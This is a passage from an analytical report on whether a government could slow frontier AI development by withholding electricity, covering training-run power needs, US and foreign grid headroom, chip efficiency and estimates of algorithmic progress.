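The limit would still apply, because it does not depend on a rival having more power. Even a developer without competitors would get a better model by a given date from a shorter run that started later, as long as chips and methods kept improving at the same rate. A shortage could raise the limit by slowing that improvement, since developers find better methods partly through experiments that need power. In the extreme case, if methods stopped improving and only the energy efficiency of chips rose, by 40 percent a year, the formula would give a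 best duration of about three years. Few companies could wait that long for one model, but a severe shortage would make long runs more sensible. A developer that could install newer chips partway through a run would have another reason to continue past the limit.

If the state runs its own project, private companies face a rival with a full electricity supply. In the 400 days they spend on one training run, the state's project could finish several, each with newer chips and methods. Foreign developers outside the state's reach could do the same.

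### Total power for AI and for all data centers

Frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates how much the five developers with the most compute had at the end of 2025, expressed as the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would provide the same capacity.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million |
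| Anthropic | 1.2 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million |

The total is about 6.1 million. At OpenAI's ratio of power to computing capacity, the five fleets would have needed about 7 GW. They would have needed about 9 GW if all their chips had been original H100s, which are less efficient than the newest ones. The Google DeepMind figure is especially uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google does not disclose how it divides chips between DeepMind and its other businesses.

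Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers worldwide had a total capacity of about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025. This power supplies frontier developers, but also smaller AI companies, businesses that run freely available models, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

In August 2025 EPRI forecast that AI data centers in the United States would need more than 50 GW by 2030. It assumed 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States, and applied growth rates from chip production and company spending. Most of the methods it compared gave 50 to 70 GW, though one based on much slower spending growth gave 30 GW.

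That starting point now looks too low. Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW is three times as high and dates from only a few months later, too soon for growth to explain the whole difference. If half of the 30 GW was in the United States, American AI capacity would reach 50 GW by the end of 2029 with growth of just 35 percent a year. At 60 percent, the low end of the rates behind EPRI's main forecast, it would approach 100 GW. But the American share is a guess, and spending may not keep rising fast enough to support the higher figure.

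*Powering Intelligence 2026*, a set of EPRI scenarios (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026), projects that all American data centers together will use 9 to 17 percent of the country's electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5 percent now. The range is 60 percent higher than in EPRI's previous scenarios. It covers much more than AI, including video streaming, cryptocurrency and ordinary business computing. At today's average demand of about 460 GW, 9 to 17 percent would be 41 to 78 GW, and somewhat more if total demand grows.

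Those figures are annual averages, while the AI forecast of 50 GW is for capacity. If AI sites drew 70 percent of their capacity on average, 50 GW would correspond to 35 GW of average demand. Subtracting the AI forecast from the other without this correction would understate the power left for data centers' other work.

To stall private AI, a state would have to limit all the private AI capacity within its borders, or forbid the owners of that capacity to rent it to frontier developers. Limiting only the computing power these developers use now would not be enough. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and more than half of the world's AI compute belongs to or serves somebody else. If a state limited power at the sites they rent now, they could outbid other customers for chips elsewhere. This can happen quickly, as it did in 2026 when Anthropic agreed to rent the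 whole of the original Colossus site from SpaceXAI. The state would not have to limit data centers that store files or stream video on ordinary processors, which are of little use for frontier training, at least until their owners install AI chips.

The choice may matter less by 2030. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute, their share grows by a third each year, and they have about 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last without an economic transformation. But if the two companies get even part of the way there, a state that wants to limit frontier developers' fleets in 2030 will have to restrict most of the country's AI capacity, which is likely to exceed 50 GW.

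## What a state has to withhold: generating capacity, reserve margins and new plants

The largest training run may need 4 to 16 GW in 2030, and all the AI data centers in the United States will probably need more than 50 GW. These amounts are small compared with the combined rating of American power plants, about 1,350 GW, but much larger relative to the spare capacity of one region or the gas plants that developers finish in a year. Which comparison is right depends on how the government withholds the power.

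### Three ways to withhold power

**Shutting off supply** means cutting electricity to a site that already uses it. The power withheld equals what the site was drawing, minus whatever its own generators replace. The government needs no spare capacity to do this, and the cut frees capacity for other customers.

American authorities have a narrow version of this power for emergencies. A Texas law of June 2025 provides for ERCOT, the state's grid operator, to order large new users to cut demand before and during an energy emergency. Elsewhere, grid operators can ask the Department of Energy for authority to move large customers onto backup generators as a last resort (Skinner 2026, *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*). Both measures are meant to get a grid through a few hours of short supply, not to cut off a data center's power for months because of what it computes.

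**Refusing new connections** means declining to serve a site that has not yet opened. The power withheld is what the site would have drawn, which is often much less than the amount refused, because developers apply for more sites than they intend to build. Suppose a developer wants one 1 GW site and applies in three states. If all three refuse, they turn down 3 GW of applications but withhold only 1 GW. If only two refuse, they withhold nothing, because the developer can build in the third.

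**Using up the headroom** means giving the grid's spare capacity to a public project, so that too little remains for private developers:

Power denied to others = public project's demand − headroom − new supply built in time

New supply here means the extra demand that new plants can serve. If the result is negative, the project withholds no power from anyone. In a region with 10 GW of headroom and 5 GW of new supply on the way, a 7 GW public project leaves private developers with all the power they wanted. A 20 GW project leaves other customers, including factories and households, 5 GW short. If AI developers accounted for half of the new demand and everyone shared the shortage equally, they would lose 2.5 GW. To put the whole shortage on them, the government would have to decide who gets connected, which it could do without building the project.

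### The power needs of a national project

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an Epoch AI analysis, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how much power a public project would need. They imagined a federal program that took over most private AI computing and spent as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. At Apollo's 0.8 percent, that would be about $244 billion a year. They reached a similar sum by projecting Nvidia's sales to American customers. That would buy the equivalent of 27 million H100 processors by the end of 2027, enough for a training run about 500 times as large as Grok 3's.

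Berg and Ho calculated that the chips would need 7.4 GW and suggested two ways to supply that power. One was to use the 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity that companies had newly planned for 2027. The other was to enlarge a site already under way, in Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, and requisition power from nearby plants under the Defense Production Act, which lets the federal government direct private supplies to national defense. By their figures, the requisition would take about 2 percent of generating capacity in Texas or 6 percent in Pennsylvania. They concluded that chips would limit the project before power did.

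The estimate of 7.4 GW looks too low. At the end of 2025, the five largest frontier developers had the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s, which needed about 7 GW. The imagined project would run more than four times as many on almost the same power two years later, although AI chips become only about 40 percent more efficient each year. Berg and Ho assume a utilization of 0.4 when estimating power, and from the arithmetic they seem to have multiplied the power by that figure. But chips training at 40 percent of their theoretical speed still draw far more than 40 percent of their rated power. If Berg and Ho did multiply by 0.4, removing that factor raises the project's requirement to about 18.5 GW.

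That is more than twice the gas capacity planned for 2027. The project might still get its power, since a government willing to requisition plants has many to choose from, but other customers would notice the loss. Even at 7.4 GW, the project could crowd out private developers if it took the new gas plants. Berg and Ho note that much of the new gas capacity was already meant for data centers, and the project would use 84 percent of the total. If it used spare capacity spread across several states, it might not displace anyone.

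The scenario is a poor model of withholding because the government begins by taking over the private companies' chips, which leaves it little reason to deny the companies electricity.

### What American power plants can supply

The United States had about 1,300 GW of nameplate capacity at the start of 2025. Developers added 53 GW that year, the most since 2002, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). That brought the total to about 1,350 GW, before subtracting plants that closed. Demand in the 48 contiguous states reached about 760 GW in July 2025, a record at the time.

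For 2026, developers planned to add 86 GW:

| Type of plant | Planned for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 GW |
| Batteries | 24 GW |
| Wind | 11.8 GW |
| Natural gas | 6.3 GW |

They will probably finish less than that by the end of the year, but figures from mid-2026 still show very fast growth. The *2026 Summer Reliability Assessment* (2026) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces grid reliability standards, found 58.5 GW more resources than a year earlier. NERC's figure covers the United States, Canada and a small part of Mexico, a larger area than EIA's. The slides accompanying the *2026 Summer Energy Market and Electric Reliability Assessment* (2026), by staff of the federal energy regulator, FERC, give an expected addition of 75 GW.

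### Why solar farms and batteries count for less

NERC reports that the 30.5 GW of solar capacity added before summer 2026 contributed 16.4 GW at peak demand, a little over half of its rated capacity. The same solar capacity would contribute almost nothing on a winter evening.

Each new solar farm also tends to add less reliable capacity than the one before. Once a region has enough solar power for hot afternoons, shortages become more likely after sunset, when more panels don't help. In Texas, the riskiest hour of summer 2026 was 9 p.m. For this reason, ERCOT has lowered the share of solar capacity it counts.

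Batteries can cover the evening, but most can run at full power for only a few hours before they need recharging. In a cold spell of several days, the grid may have little spare electricity to recharge them. NERC's chief executive made the same point to Congress after a severe winter storm. According to *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026), wind, solar and batteries make up just 7 percent of the capacity that planners count on at the winter peak. Coal and gas make up 65 percent, and nuclear, hydroelectric and other plants make up the rest.

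Accredited capacity can also change even when nobody builds or closes a plant. For the winter of 2025–26, planners counted on 14 GW less wind power than the year before, which the trade publication Utility Dive attributes to new accounting rules.

An AI site needs electricity all year, including on winter nights. Of the plants planned for 2026, only the 6.3 GW of gas plants can run for days at a time in any season, provided they have fuel. If planners credit gas plants with 80 percent of their capacity and require a 15 percent reserve margin, those plants can support about 4.4 GW of new demand. The solar farms and batteries would support a good deal more in summer and save fuel all year, but they do much less to guarantee supply in a winter storm.

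### Reserve margins and regional headroom

NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (January 2026) forecasts that summer peak demand will rise by 224 GW in ten years, up from 132 GW in the previous year's forecast. New data centers account for most of the growth. Utility Dive reports that the increase equals 24 percent of peak demand in 2025, which implies a peak of about 930 GW across NERC's whole area. NERC found that 13 of the 23 areas it assesses face problems keeping enough supply over the decade.

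NERC publishes the reserve margin it expects in each area and the margin that area requires. The difference gives the headroom:

Headroom = peak demand × (expected margin − required margin) ÷ (1 + required margin)

PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, has a summer peak of about 154 GW. NERC expected it to have a reserve margin of 29.7 percent in 2026 and gave its requirement as 18.6 percent. PJM could therefore serve about 14 GW more demand before its margin fell below the requirement. The table gives the same calculation for ERCOT and for MISO, which covers much of the Midwest and part of the South. The figures for 2030 assume that demand grows steadily until 2035.

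| Region | Margin in 2026 (required) | Headroom in 2026 | Margin in 2030 (required) | Headroom in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 29.7% (18.6%) | 14 GW | 13.9% (26.3%) | short by about 18 GW |
| MISO | 11.0% (8.1%) | 3 GW | 4.3% (8.5%) | short by about 5 GW |
| ERCOT | 28.2% (13.8%) | 10 GW | 29.9% (13.8%) | depends on cuts to large users |

Together, these regions have about 445 GW of accredited capacity. If the rest of the country had the same ratio of accredited capacity to peak demand, the national total would be between 900 and 1,000 GW, far below the nameplate figure of 1,350 GW. Most other American regions have wider margins than MISO, so national headroom is greater than the 28 GW in the table. But a region can't always import spare power from its neighbors. PJM's lines to other grids can together carry less than 2 percent of its generating capacity.

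The demand forecasts already include the private data centers that utilities expect to serve. PJM has 14 GW left in 2026 after supplying them, so a 7.4 GW public project would not have displaced any. In 2030, any part of that project would leave some customers short unless PJM gained more plants. However, some private developers would be short of power even without the project. If the grid could not have supplied a site, a government that refuses to connect it has not withheld any power, even though the refusal looks like the cause of the shortage.

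ERCOT still has a wide margin in 2030 because it plans to cut off some customers. For summer 2026, it counts 13.3 GW of demand that it can reduce when supply is tight, rising to 53.1 GW by 2030, mostly because of the new authority over large users. The previous edition's forecast for 2026 was only 2.7 GW. Without these reductions, ERCOT's expected margin for 2026 would be about 10 percent, which is below its requirement and leaves no headroom. The headroom is therefore useful mainly to customers who can stop for a few hours, as some AI sites can.

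Reserve margins describe only the peak hour. NERC also simulates every hour of the year, and rates a region high risk if it expects more than 2.4 hours of shortage annually. For 2029, it projected 3.6 hours of shortage in ERCOT, despite ERCOT's wide reserve margin, and about 10 hours in PJM.

### The dispute over the forecasts

Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026) argue in *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* that NERC's outlook is too pessimistic. They work for the consultancy Grid Strategies and wrote the review for four environmental groups. Their main objection is that NERC counts a power plant only once its owner has signed a connection agreement, but includes data centers at an earlier stage of planning.

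Brooks and colleagues therefore added plants still waiting for an agreement and reduced the total to reflect how often developers have abandoned such projects in the past. They also included electricity that regions usually import without a contract in emergencies. In a 2021 winter storm, for example, MISO imported more than 13 GW and passed 5 GW of it on to a neighbor. With both changes, most of the shortages forecast for summer 2030 disappeared.

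Utilities expect data centers in the United States to add about 90 GW of demand between 2025 and 2030. The investment bank TD Cowen estimates that the supply of chips will limit growth to 65 GW. The 25 GW difference is nearly as large as the headroom in the table. Utilities may also count the same project twice, since developers apply in several places, and many have an incentive to forecast high demand because they earn more when they invest in new plants and lines.

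NERC had already answered part of this criticism. John Moura, its director of reliability assessments, told reporters that NERC takes "quite a bit of a haircut" from the demand that developers propose (Power Magazine, *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*). His colleague Mark Olson noted in January that capacity had fallen short of projections two years in a row. In July, however, Grid Strategies (2026) claimed that new plants keep exceeding NERC's expectations. The two accounts may differ partly because Olson was describing total capacity, which also falls when old plants close.

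Events in 2026 mostly supported the critics. Resources grew by 58.5 GW, while expected peak demand rose by only 11 GW. NERC found enough supply everywhere for a normal summer, and in November it reported that the winter outlook had also improved. *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026) reports that parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England could still run short if extreme weather coincided with problems on pipelines or power lines. The critics' case is weaker for winter, because PJM's greatest risk is on cold mornings and evenings, when many of the solar farms they want to count would produce little.

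Headroom can change quickly, as in MISO, where a fast-track program for new plants could add more than 20 GW of summer capacity by 2030. NERC left these plants out of its calculation. If companies build all of them, MISO's shortage of 5 GW becomes headroom of about 13 GW. A public project meant to use up MISO's spare capacity would then have to be about 13 GW larger before it denied private developers any capacity.

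A government could also reduce the headroom by slowing the construction of power plants. Brooks and colleagues consider delays in connecting new plants the greatest threat to supply. Slowing construction would take much longer to work than refusing to connect data centers, and it would make electricity scarcer for everyone.

### Unused capacity outside the peak hours

Average US electricity demand is about 300 GW below the 2025 peak, so much of the capacity needed during peak hours is idle the rest of the time. A new data center that could cut its power use during peak hours could use part of that capacity without new plants.

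Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated the potential in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), using several years of hourly demand data for 22 grid areas that together serve about 95 percent of the country's peak demand. They added a constant new demand in each area and calculated how often it would push the total above past seasonal peaks.

If the new users gave up 0.25 percent of the electricity they could use in a year, the grids could serve 76 GW of new demand. Giving up that much is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year, though most cuts would be partial and last only a couple of hours. The grids could serve 98 GW if the users gave up 0.5 percent, and 126 GW if they gave up 1 percent.

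Even the lowest figure exceeds the 50 GW forecast for American AI data centers in 2030. A training run that lost all 22 hours would finish less than a day late. A government that used up the headroom at peak hours would therefore do little to stop developers who were willing to pause during those hours. It would have to either forbid flexible connections or use the idle capacity as well, by running its own project day and night on a much larger scale.

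The Duke estimate is roughly an upper limit, because it covers only generation and not whether power lines could carry the electricity to the new sites. Plants also need some of the low-demand months for maintenance, and not every site operator will accept interruptions. An AI site that serves customers loses more from a pause than one that only trains models, although a large developer may be able to move some of its users to another region for a few hours.

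### Getting the power to the site

A region with plenty of generating capacity may still be unable to supply a large new data center, because the site also needs a substation, transformers, circuit breakers and often a new transmission line. NERC counted nearly 900 transmission projects under construction or planned for the next decade, and at least 390 of them were behind their original schedule. New power plants also face delays, and Robb cites a median of about 33 months between a plant's connection agreement and the start of operations.

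ERCOT as a whole had enough capacity for summer 2026, but NERC warned that transmission lines into fast-growing Far West Texas could reach their limits on evenings with little wind. Operators there have procedures for cutting off customers if necessary. MISO has a similar bottleneck between its northern and southern halves, so spare capacity in one may not be able to reach the other.

Some evidence suggests that power delivery was a tighter limit than generation in 2026. Several regions lowered their demand forecasts because large sites were connecting more slowly than planned, even as new power plants outpaced demand. But late chips, local opposition and changes in developers' plans could also have delayed the sites, so the slow connections are not proof that transmission caused the delays.

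If power delivery is the limit, how much power the country generates matters much less to a government that refuses connections, because it can withhold 1 GW from a developer by blocking one substation or line. A government that uses up the headroom instead doesn't have this advantage, because its own project has to wait for the same equipment.

### The same gigawatts on four measures

The next table compares four levels of power demand with the American figures above. The lowest, one gigawatt, is roughly the demand of one of today's largest AI sites, and the other three come from EPRI's forecasts for 2030.

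| Demand | Share of nameplate capacity (1,350 GW) | Share of 2026 headroom in PJM, MISO and ERCOT (28 GW) | Share of capacity added in 2025 (53 GW) | Share of the demand that gas plants planned for 2026 could serve (4.4 GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 0.07% | 4% | 2% | 23% |
| 4 GW | 0.3% | 14% | 8% | 91% |
| 16 GW | 1.2% | 57% | 30% | 3.6 times |
| 50 GW | 3.7% | 1.8 times | 94% | 11 times |

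The 4 GW run could use 0.3 percent of the country's nameplate capacity and almost all the demand that a year's new gas plants could support. Nameplate capacity is the least useful of these measures because existing customers already depend on most of it. It shows only that the country would be barely affected if an AI site of this size stopped drawing power. Headroom and new gas plants would matter much more to a government that wanted to supply its own run.

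For a single state, 1 GW can be a lot of power. New York's grid operator expects the state to be about 225 MW short of the resources it needs in 2033 and 1,850 MW short by 2036 (Walton, 2026, *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033*). Another 1 GW site would make the 2033 shortage more than five times as large.

A government could deny AI developers 50 GW by refusing them connections, which would not require it to generate or consume any electricity. If it instead tried to use up the headroom in only the three regions in the table, its own AI project would have to absorb 28 GW of unused capacity and then another 50 GW to create the shortage. That is 78 GW in total, plus enough to absorb any new supply. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, a 78 GW project would cost about $2.3 trillion, and it would be much larger than the AI sector the government wanted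 to hold back.

The headroom in PJM and perhaps MISO may be gone by 2030, so the public project could be smaller. It would still need roughly one gigawatt for every gigawatt it denied to others, and more if factories or households bore part of the shortage.

### China and smaller countries

Other countries' grids differ greatly in size from the American one, so adding 4 GW of demand is minor in some and a national problem in others. The next table uses approximate peak demand in the mid-2020s.

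| Country | Peak demand | 1 GW | 4 GW | 16 GW | 50 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,500 GW | 0.07% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| United States | 760 GW | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 7% |
| Japan | 160 GW | 0.6% | 2.5% | 10% | 31% |
| France | 85 GW | 1.2% | 5% | 19% | 59% |
| United Kingdom | 47 GW | 2% | 9% | 34% | 106% |

China had roughly 3,900 GW of nameplate capacity at the end of 2025. It added more than 400 GW of wind and solar power that year, about eight times what the United States added from all sources. Much of this new wind and solar capacity produces nothing at the evening peak, as in America, but China is also still building large coal plants that can run then. To stall private developers by using up spare power, China's government would need an even larger public project than the American government would. It has little reason to try, because state-owned companies run nearly all of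 the grid and could refuse to connect a site.

Britain is at the other extreme. A 4 GW training site would add 9 percent to its peak demand, and 50 GW would more than double it. A public project of a few gigawatts could use up all of the country's spare capacity, and private developers who wanted sites of that size would need new plants and lines whatever the government did. Japan's peak demand is more than three times Britain's, but its grid is split between 50 hertz in the east and 60 in the west, with limited capacity to pass power between the two, so a site in Tokyo can't draw freely on spare plants in Osaka.

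France's nuclear plants help it export about 90 TWh more electricity a year than it imports, an average of 10 GW. On paper, that would supply the largest training run in 2030 if its power demand falls in the middle of EPRI's forecast. The surplus shrinks in cold weather because many French homes use electric heating, so a developer could rely on the full amount only by agreeing to use less power in winter. The French state owns EDF, which operates the nuclear plants, so it could keep the surplus from private AI developers by continuing to sell it abroad, even without an AI project of its own.

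## How efficiency gains offset lost power

A developer that can't get more electricity can still train more capable models by installing chips that perform more operations for the same energy and by using training methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations. Chip efficiency improves at a fairly steady, well-measured rate. Estimates of the yearly gain from better training methods range from almost nothing to fiftyfold or more, and researchers disagree about whether methods would keep improving if developers' computing power stopped growing.

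### Computation per watt

Pilz and colleagues measured hardware efficiency by dividing each leading AI supercomputer's theoretical 16-bit speed by the power its data center needed. This ratio rose by 34 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 25 to 43 percent. EPRI cites 26 to 40 percent a year for chips alone. The two estimates are similar because nearly all of the improvement in whole machines came from new chips. Better cooling and power conversion added less than 5 percent a year and can't add much more. At a site where overhead adds a fifth to the power of the computing hardware, removing all of it would free enough power for only 20 percent more chips.

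Newer figures show a similar pace, including a gain of a little over 40 percent a year at the largest sites. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet needed about 1,100 watts to match the computing capacity of one H100, compared with about 1,500 watts for an actual H100.

Training with shorter numbers also improves efficiency. During the years that Pilz and colleagues studied, developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training, and partly to 8-bit. EPRI assumes that 8-bit training doubles efficiency, which would add about 15 percent a year to the gains from better chips. Developers whose chips already support 8-bit arithmetic, as the H100 does, can switch without buying anything, but the switch provides only a one-time gain.

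The next table shows how much more computation a fixed amount of power supports at these rates, if the developer always has the newest chips.

| Annual gain in computation per watt | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| 26% (low estimate for chips) | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 34% (whole supercomputers) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 40% (high estimate for chips) | 2.0 times | 3.8 times |
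| 52% (EPRI's high assumption, with 8-bit numbers) | 2.3 times | 5.3 times |

Over the same four years, the computation in the largest training runs would grow about 300-fold at its usual rate.

Apart from the switch to shorter numbers, these gains require new chips. A developer with a growing power supply can add them while keeping its old chips running, but a developer under a power limit has to unplug old chips to free power for them. Suppose a site limited to 1 GW starts with chips of a single generation and replaces a third of them each year, while new chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. The site does only 13 percent more computation after one year, 45 percent more after two, and about twice as much after three. Its computing power then grows by 40 percent a year but stays about a quarter below that of a site with only the newest chips.

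Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware of Colossus, which needed 300 MW, cost about $7 billion, or $23 billion per gigawatt. At that price, replacing a third of the chips each year would cost about $8 billion per gigawatt. A fleet of 5 to 6 GW, the size forecast for both OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026, would need $39 billion to $47 billion a year to keep up with better chips. The true cost could be quite different, since the hardware estimates can be off by a factor of three.

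A power limit makes hardware progress more expensive for developers but does not stop it. Chip makers would keep improving their products for customers elsewhere, and a developer with limited power would have a strong reason to buy the improved chips. To prevent this, a state would have to restrict chip sales as well as electricity.

### How researchers measure progress in methods

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability. If a model with a certain capability took 60 trillion trillion operations to train last year and takes 10 trillion trillion this year, algorithmic efficiency has risen sixfold. A developer's effective compute is the computation it actually uses multiplied by this factor.

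"Methods" here includes training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 guide by Anson Ho, suggests that most of the gain may come from data. Developers have replaced raw web text with filtered and artificial text aimed at the skills they want models to learn.

The standard historical estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others, who found that the computation needed for language models' initial training fell about threefold each year from 2012 to 2023, or about 22,000-fold in total. With updated data, the 95 percent confidence interval for the annual gain runs from 1.5 to 64 times. Parker Whitfill, an MIT researcher, has argued that the estimate could be much too high or too low because it assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time.

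Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a faster rate of about sixfold a year. Most tests are too hard for old models or too easy for new ones, so they first built a scale that covered both. Using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, they gave each model a capability and each test a difficulty, choosing the numbers that best predicted the scores. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

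They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training computation:

Capability = k × ln(computation) + b

Here k measures how much more computation helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k separately from better methods, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained in the same way. Only three groups of models, all from Meta's Llama series, had enough data, and the average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the annual gain in efficiency was:

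e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it can change the result substantially. The first two Llama generations give gains of about 5 and 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range is 1 to 50 times a year. They found a gain of about 9 times a year when they tracked the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not those models were the most capable.

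These figures also suggest that better methods alone would add about 0.3 points of capability a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Frontier capability has risen by about 0.55 points a year, so if methods kept improving at the same rate, a developer whose computation stopped growing would still progress at slightly more than half its previous speed. This estimate is very rough because k is uncertain, and methods could add anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 points a year.

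The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and measured, for each score on an index of ten tests, how quickly the smallest amount of computation used to reach it fell. The median decline was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the scores Scher trusted most was nearly 60-fold.

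The results for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and some depended on only two or three models. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suggested that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the estimate. Scher repeated the calculation without them and still found an average of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold. The critic accepted this but said the figures may still be too high because developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests, and because reasoning models move some computation from training to use, where Scher's measure does not count it.

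| Estimate | What it measures | Annual gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024 | Initial training, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models at the frontier of capability | 6 times | 1 to 50 times |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with an existing capability | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 times (Scher's forecast for the following year) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All stages of training, Ho's best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 times |

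### Catching up is easier than leading

The estimates differ partly because they cover different years and stages of training. They also differ because MIRI's high figures measure how quickly developers can reproduce what a larger training run has already achieved, and the existence of the first model makes this much easier.

A developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI describes an early case in which DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training computation. Developers who follow the leader can also copy its published methods, and they know in advance that the result is possible.

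Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a newsletter from April 2026, considers whether developers with little computing power can compete. They can copy the leaders' methods, train on the output of the leaders' models, or improve their own algorithms and data faster than the leaders do. Only the last could put them ahead. The estimate of about six times a year is therefore a better guide to how fast a capped developer could advance the frontier, although Ho's guess of ten is also plausible.

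The catch-up rate matters if a state withholds power to keep its own project ahead. If the project sells access to its best model, private developers can train on the model's output and catch up at the faster rate. To protect its lead, the state would have to deny private developers that output as well as electricity. Private developers could also train on the output of foreign models.

### A model in which methods depend on computing power

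All these estimates come from years when developers' computing power was growing rapidly. A power shortage would also limit their experiments, which could slow the efficiency gains expected to offset the lost power.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how large this effect could be. It measures capability by time horizon, a statistic from the research group METR. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

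They assumed that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute:

Time horizon = F(A × C)

C is the computation used to train the model, A is algorithmic efficiency, and F is some function that the data have to reveal. They then used a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

Increase in A per year = constant × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

E is the computation used for experiments. A larger λ means that additional experiments help more, and a larger β means that improvements become harder to find as methods get better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

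Growth rate of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β

If A^β grows faster than E^λ, progress in methods slows down. If it grows more slowly, progress speeds up. The growth rate therefore settles at the point where the two grow equally fast:

Growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

So methods keep improving at a steady rate only if the computing power for experiments keeps growing.

The last step connects this to capability. Suppose a 1 percent increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by s percent. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of research compute, C and E grow at the same rate, which gives:

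Growth rate of time horizon = s × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of research compute

From 2019 to 2025, both time horizons and research compute grew at roughly steady rates. In this model, that is possible only if s is constant, which makes the growth rate of time horizons proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of time horizons. These rates are logarithmic, so halving fourfold growth a year gives twofold growth a year.

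Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's projections, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028. AI systems then reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If they must succeed 80 percent of the time instead of half, they reach it seven years later than if the old trend had continued.

The proportional rule describes the rate at which progress eventually settles. A developer whose compute stopped growing would still run as many experiments as before, so its methods would keep improving for a while. If β is 1 and methods had been improving by a factor of 3.5 a year, the rate that Whitfill and colleagues infer from their data, then after a freeze algorithmic efficiency would rise by the same amount each year instead of by the same factor. Efficiency would grow by a factor of 2.25 in the first year, 1.6 in the second and 1.4 in the third. A state that froze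 a developer's power would therefore have to wait for much of the effect.

### The test on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5

The forecasts require s to stay the same as models grow and methods change. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same methods for every model but different amounts of computation. If the theory is right, a graph of time horizon against training computation on logarithmic scales should show a straight line for each family, and the two lines should have the same slope.

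Most of the time horizons are estimates based on scores on other tests. Llama's was measured directly on METR's tasks, but with less care than METR normally takes. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation within the groups of results, which had 30 data points in total.

The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which made the ratio of data to model size vary within the family. After correcting for this, Whitfill and colleagues could explain about 95 percent of the variation. They estimated s at 0.454, so ten times as much training computation makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

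Two families are a small sample, and a slight flattening remained after the correction. If the flattening is real, each increase in computation helps larger models less, and a compute slowdown causes longer delays. In the forecast based on OpenAI's projections, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon grows from two years to seven.

The test supports the claim that a model's time horizon grows with its training computation when methods stay the same. Its larger gap, for predicting the effects of a power limit, is that it does not show that methods improve more slowly when developers have less computing power for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that they do, partly because it made the mathematics simpler.

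Recent history doesn't settle whether methods can keep improving without more compute. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, which they link to reasoning models. According to Epoch AI's guide, capability also improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training computation. This looks like progress in methods that did not depend on more compute. But OpenAI's total capacity tripled during 2025, so larger experiments could explain some of the progress.

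### How much computing power a new method needs

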